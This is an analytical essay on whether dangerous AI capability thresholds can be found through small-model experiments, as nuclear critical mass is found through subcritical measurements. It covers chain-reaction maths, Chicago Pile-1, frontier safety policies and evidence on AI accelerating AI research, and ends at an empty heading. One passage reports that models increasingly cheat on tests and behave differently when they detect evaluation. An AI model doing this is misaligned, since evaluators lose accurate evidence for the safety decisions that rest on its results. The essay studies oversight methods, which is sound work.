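# Can dangerous AI capability thresholds be found the way critical mass is found?

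## The proposal and the basic terms

Nuclear criticality safety is the branch of nuclear engineering that works to prevent accidental chain reactions. Its engineers need to predict when a chain reaction would sustain itself in a given piece of equipment, without letting that happen. So they measure systems that cannot yet sustain a reaction, estimate the critical point from those measurements, and keep operations below it by a set margin. Companies that build large AI models have a similar problem. At some level of capability, a model may become able to do severe harm or help someone else do it, and developers want to know where that level is before they reach it. The question is whether they could find it the same way, with small experiments and a margin.

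For some years companies justified releasing their models by arguing that a model that can't do dangerous things must be safe to release, as Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes. A company tests the model after building it, so if the tests find a dangerous capability, the dangerous model already exists. Somebody could steal it, and the tests themselves carry some risk. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) covers an incident in which OpenAI models under test got into another company's live systems. A developer enlarging a familiar design can at least look at the previous model, but a new kind of model may have no useful predecessor. A method that works from small experiments would be most useful in that case.

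### Chain reactions

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases a few neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while the rest leak out of the system or are absorbed without causing fission. The effective multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. When k is 1, the reaction holds steady and the system is critical. When k is below 1, the reaction dies out and the system is subcritical. When k is above 1, the reaction grows and the system is supercritical. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives the example of k = 1.1, where each generation of neutrons is a tenth larger than the one before.

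The US Department of Energy (DOE), in *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, gives the rule for what happens over many generations. If N₀ neutrons start the first generation, then after n generations there are

N = N₀ × kⁿ

A difference of 0.004 in k can determine whether a chain reaction runs away or fades. In DOE's worked example, 1,000 neutrons at k = 1.002 become 1,105 after 50 generations. The same calculation for k = 0.998 gives about 905, which is not very different. After 1,000 generations, the first system has about 7,400 neutrons and the second about 135. This need not take long, since a neutron generation lasts a small fraction of a second.

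Enrico Fermi's team deliberately took a system across this line on 2 December 1942, in the Chicago Pile-1 experiment. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky retells it in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). The team drew a neutron-absorbing control rod out of the pile a little at a time. After each early step the radiation rose and then levelled off, and at the first step Fermi pointed in advance to where on the chart the pen would stop. In mid-afternoon he ordered one more step and announced that this time the trace would keep climbing, which it did. The pile had reached k = 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes that Fermi let it run. That is fourteen doublings, or a factor of about 16,000.

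Other people have made a system supercritical by accident. Engineers call the resulting burst of fission an excursion. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) lists 22 such accidents in plants that process nuclear material and another 38 in reactors and critical experiments. These accidents are much of the reason the field keeps margins.

### Models, training and dangerous capabilities

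A large language model is a neural network, which amounts to a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. Its architecture is the set of operations in that calculation and the way they connect. Two networks can share an architecture and still differ in size, training data or training procedure. Most recent language models use a variant of one architecture, the transformer, and most of what researchers know about how models improve as they grow comes from studying transformers.

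In the main stage of training, called pretraining, the network works through a huge quantity of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every fragment of text that might come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the numbers so that the fragment that did come next would have received a higher probability. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model is still doing at this. For a text of N fragments it is

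L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the true first fragment, p₂ the probability it gave to the true second one, and so on. A model that always gave the true fragment a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3 (with natural logarithms). At one in five the loss would be about 1.6, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Developers can measure this cheaply, on a model of any size and at any moment in training, so it is an obvious candidate for the quantity to watch. It is also only a measure of text prediction. Nobody is worried about text prediction as such.

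Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can calculate it before training starts, and regulators have used it as a stand-in for capability. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and US Executive Order 14110 (since revoked) set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Compute is an imperfect stand-in because a better architecture can get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a limit that made sense for one design may be too high for the next.

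Developers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions that people can't answer by searching the web. According to Transformer, models reached human-level performance on it within a year of its release in 2023. When models score close to the maximum, researchers call a benchmark saturated, and it can no longer show how much better a stronger model is. A benchmark score is closer than pretraining loss to what worries people, but a model that answers hard biology questions may still be unable to help somebody make a weapon.

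A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that would materially help cause severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's definitions of the critical level in three domains. A model reaches the critical level for weapons if it could guide a non-expert through reliably producing and deploying a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, beyond what other public tools already make possible. It reaches the level for cyber operations if it would let a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. It reaches the level for AI research if it could replace the human researchers and fully automate the development of further models that pose severe risks.

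Levels like these are capability thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines them as model capabilities, fixed in advance, at which a developer or regulator considers additional safety measures necessary. The developer may go ahead until a model reaches the threshold, and after that only with adequate measures in place. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, calls promises of this form if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment until they are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have policies built around capability thresholds. An if-then commitment depends on somebody noticing in time that a model has the capability, and the criticality method would be used to detect this.

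### The argument in five premises

Suppose a company plans to train a very large model with a new architecture it has designed. Under the proposal, it would train a series of small models, each somewhat larger than the last, and take the same measurement on every one. It would fit a curve to the results and find the amount of training compute at which the curve reaches the dangerous level. It would then subtract a margin for error and use no more than that amount to train the large model. Five things have to be true for this method to be safe.

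1. There is a definite threshold. Some point exists, in training compute or size or whatever else the developer controls, below which the model lacks the dangerous capability and above which it has it.
2. Small experiments yield a quantity that changes measurably as the threshold nears. It must move well before the threshold, and in a regular enough way that a developer can project where it is heading.
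3. The relation found in the experiments holds for the system of interest, including a new design.
4. A margin can be sized to cover the remaining error. That includes errors in measurement and projection that the developer knows about, and some allowance for errors that nobody has spotted.
5. Experiments below the threshold are harmless, so that looking for the danger doesn't create it.

If all five hold, a developer can estimate where a dangerous capability will appear, stop short of it, and run no serious risk in making the estimate.

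The first premise holds almost by definition for nuclear systems, since k = 1 is a precise condition. The developer's thresholds quoted above depend on phrases like "material uplift" and "moderately skilled", which may not mark a sharp boundary. The second premise also holds for nuclear systems. Engineers have the inverse multiplication plot, a graph that reaches zero at the critical point, so they know in advance what value to watch for. An AI developer would have to find a similar quantity, and emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, give reason to doubt that one always exists. AI tests also have a problem that nuclear measurements don't. If a model's results change because it has detected the test, they are a poor basis for a curve. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger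 can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn when they are being evaluated.

The argument depends most on the third premise when the design is new, which is the most important case. Small models of the new design can show how it behaves at small scale. Anything else the developer relies on, such as how a given loss translates into a given skill, probably comes from experience with older architectures, and somebody has to show that it carries over. The margin in premise 4 also depends on this, because if the relation fails for the new design, the developer can't use the scatter of points around the old curve to decide how large the margin should be.

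Physics supports Premise 5 for a subcritical assembly, because a chain reaction dies out when k is below 1. But the experimenter has to know that the assembly is subcritical and will stay so. Fermi knew this from theory before the rod moved. An AI developer without such a theory is relying partly on the experiments to find the threshold and partly on already being below it when running them.

### Published sources for the argument

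No published work appears to set out the criticality comparison in full for capability thresholds. The argument above is assembled from published parts.

The AI half is easier to find. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) recommends that before a frontier training run, one intended to produce a leading-edge model, developers test weaker models and try to forecast how the planned one will turn out. The weaker models can be left over from earlier runs or built as experiments on the way to the new one. If the results are concerning enough, the developer should delay the run, or pause it if it has begun. A developer who isn't confident of training a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller one. This assumes that weaker models give early warning and that testing them is acceptable, which are effectively premises 2 and 5. Training a smaller model provides a kind of margin, but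 an unquantified one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) similarly suggests that evaluation results could inform predictions made before training, so that developers can avoid certain models altogether.

The nuclear comparison is older, but nearly all earlier uses of it concern something other than dangerous capability thresholds. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) compared a machine that receives an idea to an atomic pile of less than critical size, in which the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away. He asked whether machines had anything corresponding to a larger pile, where the disturbance grows. Yudkowsky retells the Chicago experiment and then asks what an AI's "average neutron multiplication factor" would be, where the AI's improvements to itself are what multiply. Yudkowsky calls the analogy inexact because a pile repeats the same event, whereas a self-improving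 AI has to find a new improvement each time, so nobody should expect its growth to be as smooth and calculable as a pile's. A reader commenting on another post in the series, *Recursion Magic*, asked whether there might be a critical mass of intelligence and whether anyone could calculate it. This is close to the present question, but the commenter meant the point at which self-improvement takes off.

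In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), Grace explains that the analogy concerns a single pile's quick passage from almost inert to extremely reactive, not the jump in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought in 1945. Grace warns against inferring from that jump that AI will arrive just as abruptly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives a more detailed mathematical account of the self-improvement version. It starts from a standard model in which an AI system's capability A grows at a rate proportional to Aʳ. Growth is exponential at r = 1 and slower below 1, while above 1 capability reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord then shows that such a singularity can occur only if the time needed to go once round the feedback loop shrinks towards zero.

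Like k = 1, r = 1 is a threshold that comes from a formula, but it marks a change in how fast capability grows, whereas a capability threshold marks a level of capability. A model could reach the level needed to help with a biological weapon without any feedback loop, and Ord's equations would not show where that level was.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the companion site to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is probably the closest published comparison, but it counts against the proposal. It says that Chicago Pile-1 had few visible safety measures and ended well because Fermi understood the process and had predicted the critical point. Nobody understands AI even a fraction as well, according to the page, and the dangerous point is unknown. The page proposes no programme of small experiments, and if it is right, premises 2 and 3 fail because there is no theory to support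 them. It also concedes that Fermi could have been wrong, and cites the 1954 Castle Bravo weapon test, which gave three times the expected yield because the designers wrongly took part of the fuel to be inert. The unspecified part of a margin is meant to cover errors of this kind.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. They fall into four areas: the early development of transformative technologies, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Finding thresholds by subcritical experiment is not one of these areas. Some critics find the two technologies too different for the analogy to hold. Hatz argues that most uses of it don't need close similarity, because they supply vocabulary, cautionary tales and a sense of which policies are thinkable. This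 defence doesn't cover the criticality proposal, which borrows a method of measurement. The method gives a safe answer for AI only if the five premises are true of AI.

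## What counts as a threshold in physics and in AI

The first premise is that a definite threshold exists. For a chain reaction it does, and the reason is short enough to write down. If a neutron generation lasts a time ℓ on average, the number of neutrons N changes at roughly the rate

dN/dt = (k − 1) × N / ℓ

Both N and ℓ are positive, so the population grows when k is above 1 and shrinks when k is below 1. People can change k by rearranging the material or changing what surrounds it, but the k of a given system doesn't depend on what they know about it, what they want it for or how much risk they will accept.

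Criticality engineers choose how far below 1 to keep the neutron multiplication factor. This margin allows for their possible errors and does not change the critical point. An AI developer has to choose both the threshold and the margin.

### The wording of capability thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, includes a threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

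Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) quotes the corresponding thresholds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind used in 2024. OpenAI's threshold covered a model that gives "meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Google DeepMind's threshold covered a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", where this could increase the person's ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means". Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

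All three depend on who is using the model, what harm that person might do, and somebody's judgment of how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". A model that cuts a week of library work to an afternoon has helped, but whether that help is significant depends on how much extra risk the developer will accept.

Another problem with comparing a model to other means is that those means change. Suppose a company's model gives novices a lot of help that they couldn't get elsewhere, and then a rival releases an equally good model without safeguards. If the rival's model counts as "other means", the first model no longer adds anything, so it falls below the threshold even though it hasn't changed. Anthropic avoids this in a separate threshold for novel weapons by fixing the comparison at a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That seems sensible, but the choice of year is a convention,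 and 2022 or 2024 would have given a somewhat different threshold.

For the novel weapons threshold, a developer also has to specify the user, what the model can do, and how severe the harm would be. The user is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. The model must be able to stand in for specialists who number perhaps a few hundred worldwide, so that the team can get from design to deployment without recruiting one. The harm must be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May to match more closely the threat it was worried about. A company should improve a bad definition, but the revision can change whether a model meets the threshold even if the model stays the same. Whether a uranium system is critical depends on its physical properties, so rewording a definition can't change it.

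### Acceptable risk and tripwires

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung try to give these choices a firmer basis. They distinguish a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do, from a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

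Other industries already use limits of this kind. US aviation rules require failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These numbers are precise, but people chose them, and neither label applies to risks between the two British figures.

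Koessler and colleagues would like developers to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then builds a risk model that describes how a model's abilities could lead to harm. The developer uses the risk model to estimate the capability level at which the risk would become too high given certain safeguards, and sets the capability threshold there. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and use risk thresholds to inform but not determine where the capability thresholds are set.

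Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers an if-then commitment a tripwire. Candidates include the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, and the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. To qualify, a capability must fit a plausible account of how harm would happen. Karnofsky also looks for either a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.

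Another of his conditions is that reducing the risk could require challenging measures, since an easy fix would make a tripwire unnecessary. Whether a capability belongs on the list therefore depends on the state of the defences as well as on the model. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud, where early incidents might lead banks to invest in better detection before the losses became very large.

Karnofsky's most useful suggestion for the criticality method is the limit eval, the hardest test of a capability that anyone could in principle run and use for a decision. A limit eval for weapons might test whether the model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, because success in a controlled test might not carry over to the real world. But no harder practical test could show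 that the model lacks it, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

A limit eval would give the developer something definite to measure. The developer could specify the kind of amateur, the task, the time allowed and the tools, and set the threshold at, say, one success in five attempts. A curve of success rate against training compute would then cross that threshold at a particular amount of compute. This is enough for the first premise to hold, because a threshold can be definite without marking a change in kind, as a speed limit is.

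A stipulated line of this sort has one advantage over k = 1 and one disadvantage. A small overshoot need not be disastrous, because a model that succeeds 21% of the time is hardly more dangerous than one that succeeds 19% of the time. On the other hand, nothing special happens to the model at 20%, so there is no reason to expect any quantity inside it to change in a characteristic way as the line approaches. (Some abilities may appear abruptly as models grow, but nothing guarantees that the jump will fall where the developer has drawn the line.)

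### A model that helps only novices

Suppose a model greatly improves a novice's chance of making a biological weapon but doesn't help an expert, who already knows everything the model could explain. Has the model crossed a threshold?

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes such cases in terms of gates and ladders. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder up to it consists of expertise, money, materials, equipment, staff and whatever else the actor needs. Actors start with different rungs in place, and AI can supply some of the missing ones. The height of a gate represents how hard it is to reach, not how severe the harm would be.

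On this view, the model has helped the novice a great deal and the expert not at all. Whether the novice can now cause harm depends on what they still lack. Without a laboratory, they may be unable to cause it even after a large improvement in knowledge. An expert with a laboratory may have been able to cause the harm already, in which case the model makes no difference.

Under Anthropic's policy, a model that significantly helps a novice with a science degree but can't replace a scarce specialist would be over the threshold for known weapons and under the threshold for novel ones. Karnofsky's list similarly has separate tripwires for advising non-experts and for assisting a state weapons programme. Separate thresholds are a reasonable way to write a policy, but they mean that biological capability has several dangerous levels, one for each kind of user.

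A risk threshold would give a different answer again, since it depends on how many people of each kind would try. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that 1,000 novices and 10 experts attempt an attack over some period. Without the model, a novice succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and an expert once in 20. The expected number of successful attacks is

1,000 × 0.00001 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.51

If the model makes each novice a hundred times likelier to succeed, the first term rises from 0.01 to 1 and the total nearly triples to 1.5. If only 10 novices would ever try, the total rises from 0.5001 to 0.51, or about 2%. The model gives each novice the same help in both cases, so whether it exceeds a given limit on risk depends on how many novices would try, which no one could learn by experimenting on the model.

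Whether a model "helps a novice greatly" depends on what the experimenters measure. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 10% of the internet-only group succeeded, that would mean about 34% of the group with the model did.) But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. A model could therefore cross a threshold based on written protocols without crossing one based on laboratory work. The models in the laboratory trial are now old, and a non-significant effect in a trial of that size doesn't rule out a modest one.

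CSIS also warns that results vary with the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the user's skill. Similarly, a nuclear engineer calculating k has to describe the whole system, including its surroundings, but those are physical and the engineer can often control them. An AI model's surroundings include everyone who might use it and anything they might later connect it to.

### AI research that speeds up AI research

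A critical point is more plausible for the proposed danger of AI systems helping to improve AI systems, because each improvement may help produce the next, as each fission does in a chain reaction.

Turing applied a version of this comparison to ideas in 1950. He thought that most human minds were subcritical, since an idea presented to one produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a small proportion were supercritical and could turn an idea into a whole theory. Yudkowsky's question about an AI's neutron multiplication factor applies the same test to improvements. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he framed the question in economic terms, as one about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to build better AI.

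A standard model from the economics of research shows what the critical condition would be. Let A be the quality of AI software and L the amount of research labour, and suppose that A grows each year by a fraction

g = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra labour speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that doubling the quality of the software doubles the effective labour. Then L is proportional to A, and g is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

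The ratio λ/β is the return to software research, and it corresponds to k here. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, each doubling of A takes about 13% less time than the last. If β is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes about 15% more. The boundary between the two cases is λ/β = 1, and it doesn't depend on what a company writes in its policy.

There are two ways to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities, compared both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help. For the second, automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and continuing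 the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, with a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. At double the rate, two years of that progress would happen in one, for a factor of 81. But Anthropic still chose the factor of two. The requirement about further acceleration is closer to a criticality condition, though that acceleration only has to seem likely.

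In fact a doubling could occur well below the critical point. Suppose that in the same model, AI multiplies the output of a steadily growing human staff. An improvement of 1% in the software eventually leads to a further λ/β percent, which leads to another (λ/β)² percent, and so on. Writing ρ for the ratio, the total is

1 + ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + … = 1/(1 − ρ)

which is 2 when ρ is one half. AI would then have doubled the long-run rate of progress, but progress would still depend on the growing human staff and would slow if the staff stopped growing. If ρ is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value and the process no longer needs the outside supply.

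### Evidence on whether the loop sustains itself

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside investigation of whether AI is speeding up research at a leading company. METR had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated from benchmark scores that capabilities had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

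These figures are close enough to 2 that people have disagreed about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version as adding that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated that one set of figures in that version implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

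*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic published an assessment that its newest released model had not met the threshold, and a day later told investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count what it expects as well as what it observes. This makes the assessment very different from a measurement of k. Moving k from 0.998 to 1.002 changes whether a chain reaction dies out, whereas moving from 1.97 to 2 under Anthropic's policy changes which measures the policy calls for, but nothing in particular about the research.

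Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the company's earlier threshold for AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers, as Cotra (2026) works out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities come from training compute as well as better algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than a factor of 2. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour (λ = 0.5 in the model above), so labour has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9. Because faster research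 uses up the easy improvements sooner, the factor needed by now may be about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

Cotra argues that this could compound. Better models would speed up researchers further, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The argument holds only if λ/β is above 1 and stays there. A tenfold increase in effective labour shows that AI is contributing a great deal of labour, but it doesn't establish that condition because it barely constrains β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

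Some evidence supports Cotra. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds this conclusion unsurprising and thinks full self-improvement may be less than a year away. But Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the most directly relevant evidence.

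The most serious objection is probably that experiments need compute. The square-root rule assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of computers, though at a worsening rate. If testing an idea requires a large training run, having ten times as many ideas may only lengthen the queue for computers. In the model, λ would then fall as labour grew, and a process that began above the critical point could drop below it.

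The benchmark evidence is also limited, because it comes from well-specified tasks and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But METR lists possible errors in both directions, so none of this shows that the true figure is lower than 2.

People remain part of AI development for now. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and states that this has not happened and is not inevitable. It also reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. That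 increase could come from a loop that would keep itself going or from one that only multiplies human effort.

Fermi could tell a subcritical pile from a supercritical one by waiting to see whether the radiation levelled off. The equivalent test for AI would be whether the rate of progress settles at about twice its old value or keeps rising while compute grows no faster than before. One year's estimate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, isn't enough to tell which is happening. Collecting a longer record would mean letting the process run, and if it turned out to be supercritical, the developer would find out only after crossing the threshold.

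## How subcritical experiments locate the critical point

Premise 2 requires a quantity that gives measurable warning of the threshold. In nuclear systems, that quantity is neutron multiplication. Engineers place a neutron source in or beside a subcritical system and measure how much the system multiplies the source's neutrons. This multiplication rises in a known way as k approaches 1.

### Neutron multiplication

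In a subcritical system any one batch of neutrons dies out, so without a source there would soon be little to measure. A source keeps supplying new ones. On average, each source neutron leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on. Counting the original neutron, the total is

M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying both sides by k gives the same series without its first term. So M − kM = 1, and therefore

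M = 1/(1 − k)

The neutron multiplication, M, is the total number of neutrons that each source neutron accounts for. It is 2 at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999, and it grows without limit as k approaches 1. At k = 1, every term in the series 1 + k + k² + … is 1, so the series has no finite sum.

This makes M awkward to plot. If it has gone from 10 to 100, the critical point is clearly closer, but it is hard to judge by eye where a steepening curve will become vertical. The US Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the wartime bomb project, makes the same point about the first reactor: an approach to infinity is hard to observe. The solution is to turn the formula upside down:

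1/M = 1 − k

As k rises, 1/M falls in a straight line and reaches zero at k = 1. An engineer can make an inverse multiplication plot, which graphs 1/M against the amount of fuel, and extend the line to zero to find the critical amount.

In practice a detector catches only a fraction of the neutrons. If the source emits S neutrons per second and the detector registers a fraction c of the multiplied total, the count rate is C = c × S × M, so

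1/C = (1 − k)/(c × S)

Changing c or S stretches or shrinks the graph vertically but doesn't move the point where it reaches zero. The engineer therefore doesn't need to know either number, as long as both stay constant.

### The first reactor

Fermi established this method on Chicago Pile-1, according to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021). His team built the pile in horizontal layers during the autumn of 1942. Every night they left a small metal foil near the centre, where neutrons made it radioactive, and the next morning they measured its activity (Fermi, 1952, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*). The reading rose from 42 counts per minute at the 15th layer to 12,400 at the 54th.

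The inverse of these readings needed a correction because the team relied on neutrons that the fuel emitted spontaneously, not a separate source, so each new layer strengthened the source as well as raising k. Fermi calculated that in a pile whose materials could only just sustain a reaction at infinite size, the activity at the centre would grow with the square of the pile's radius. He therefore divided the square of the effective radius by the measured activity, a ratio that would stay constant for such a pile. For the real pile, it fell from 390 at the 15th layer to 149 at the 36th and 9.5 at the 54th, and the trend indicated that it would reach zero at about the 56th.

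Well before that layer, the team put neutron-absorbing strips into the pile. Once a day they took the strips out, with precautions, to check how close the pile was to the critical point. With the strips in, they could build to the 57th layer, about one past the critical point, without starting a self-sustaining reaction. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Herbert Anderson's Interview (1965)*, Anderson, who ran the night shift, says he had agreed with Fermi to stop at the predicted layer, so on the last night he locked the absorbers in place and went home. The US Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) reports that Fermi had predicted the critical point days earlier, "almost to the exact brick".

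Predictions made before construction were less accurate. The researchers had built thirty smaller subcritical piles, partly to measure k for different materials and arrangements. Fermi later found that such experiments had underestimated k by about 0.003 or 0.004. The design also included a deliberate margin, and the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Those estimates were cautious about whether the pile would work, but they erred in the wrong direction for safety. A crew that relied on them alone would have passed the critical point with a quarter of the estimated height still to build.

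Measurements on the pile itself revealed this before it was half finished. The AI proposal depends more on the kind of evidence that came from the thirty separate piles, because it uses a series of small models. Testing the large model repeatedly during its training would be the closest equivalent to Fermi's nightly readings.

### When the plot is not a straight line

Suppose that 1/M is 0.8 after 10 layers and 0.6 after 20. It has fallen by 0.2 in 10 layers and has 0.6 left to fall, so a straight line reaches zero 30 layers later, at layer 50. The builders continue to layer 30, where they expect 0.4 from the line but measure 0.3. 1/M has now fallen by 0.3 in the last 10 layers and has 0.3 left to fall, so the new estimate is layer 40, and even that is too high if the curve is still steepening. Builders who trusted the first estimate and went straight to layer 45 would have passed the critical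 point.

The plot bends because the builders control the number of layers rather than k, and equal additions of layers don't raise k by equal amounts. In this example, the second set of 10 layers raises k from 0.2 to 0.4, and the third raises it from 0.4 to 0.7.

Zsolnay (2020), in *Critical and Subcritical Experiments Using the Training Nuclear Reactor*, a laboratory manual for students in Budapest, explains how this can happen. The effect of a piece of fuel depends on where it goes and what is already there. If the most effective pieces go in last, the curve steepens and each straight line overestimates the amount needed. The same happens if a badly placed detector barely registers the first few additions. If the most effective pieces go in first and the detector is well placed, the curve flattens as it falls. Each straight line then reaches zero too early and underestimates the amount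 needed, which is the safer error.

*Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments*, a conference paper, confirms that the plot is usually a curve and can overestimate or underestimate the critical point. The position of the neutron source also matters, so two sources that emit the same number of neutrons don't necessarily contribute equally to multiplication.

### The conditions for a safe approach

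Hutchinson and colleagues list what has to stay constant as the system grows: the strength of the source, the efficiency of the detector and the detector's view of the system. A change in any of these can look like a change in multiplication. If the detector in the example registers a fifth fewer neutrons than it should at layer 30, a true value of 0.3 appears as 0.375, and the estimate becomes 47 layers instead of 40.

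Additions also have to be small. Zsolnay's students withdraw a control rod instead of adding fuel, and at each step they move it only a third or a quarter of the way to the estimated critical position. In the layer example, the builders at layer 20 had an estimate of 50, so the one-third rule lets them add 10 layers, which takes them to layer 30. With the estimate then at 40, their next step would be about three layers. A step under this rule can reach the critical point only if the true distance is at most a third of the estimated distance.

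After each step, the students make a new estimate from a line through the two most recent points, because the early readings no longer match the current slope.

*Procedure for Critical Experiment*, the written instructions for starting the Raleigh Reactor, has similar rules. The operators leave the source alone while they add fuel, extrapolate again after each addition, and add smaller amounts near the critical point. Whoever adds fuel must be ready to withdraw the same amount immediately.

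Experimenters must also wait before taking a reading, because multiplication builds up over many generations, and the closer k is to 1, the more generations it takes. The neutron population comes within 1% of its final level after about 7 generations at k = 0.5, but only after about 460 at k = 0.99. If the reading is taken too early, it is too low, so 1/M comes out too high and the critical point seems further away than it is.

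Los Alamos made prediction from subcritical measurements a standing requirement after fatal accidents in 1945 and 1946.

### Why early estimates scatter

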